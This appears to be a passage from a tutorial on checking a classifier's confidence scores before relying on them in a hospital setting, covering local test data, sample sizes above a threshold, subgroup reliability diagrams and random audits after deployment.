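
### Checks before acting on confidence

1. **Test on data from the setting of use.** Label new examples from the hospital, scanner and period in which the model will run, and keep them separate from those used to fit a temperature or choose a threshold. Screen for impossible or unfamiliar inputs before looking at the confidence, because a high confidence doesn't rule them out.

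2. **Count the cases above the threshold.** To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of these predictions are wrong, we need 59 cases with no errors, 93 with one or 124 with two. If the true error rate is 3%, it takes roughly 600 cases to have a good chance of showing that it is below 5%. Check the predictions just above the threshold separately, since thousands of easy cases at 0.999 can hide a high error rate at 0.96.

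3. **Draw a reliability diagram for each important subgroup.** Define the groups using only information available before the outcome. If we pick out the days on which it stayed dry, even a perfect forecaster's chances of rain will look too high. Small groups give noisy diagrams, and if we test 20 groups at the 5% level, we should expect about one to fail by chance.

4. **Keep checking after deployment.** If the hospital reviews only low-confidence predictions, it may never learn that the confident ones have become less accurate. It should also review a random sample of those it acts on. For the invented network, reviewing 40 of the 800 predictions at 0.99 would cost 20. If 1% of the 800 were wrong, the sample would contain three or more errors less than 1% of the time. At the actual rate of 14%, it would do so about 93% of the time.
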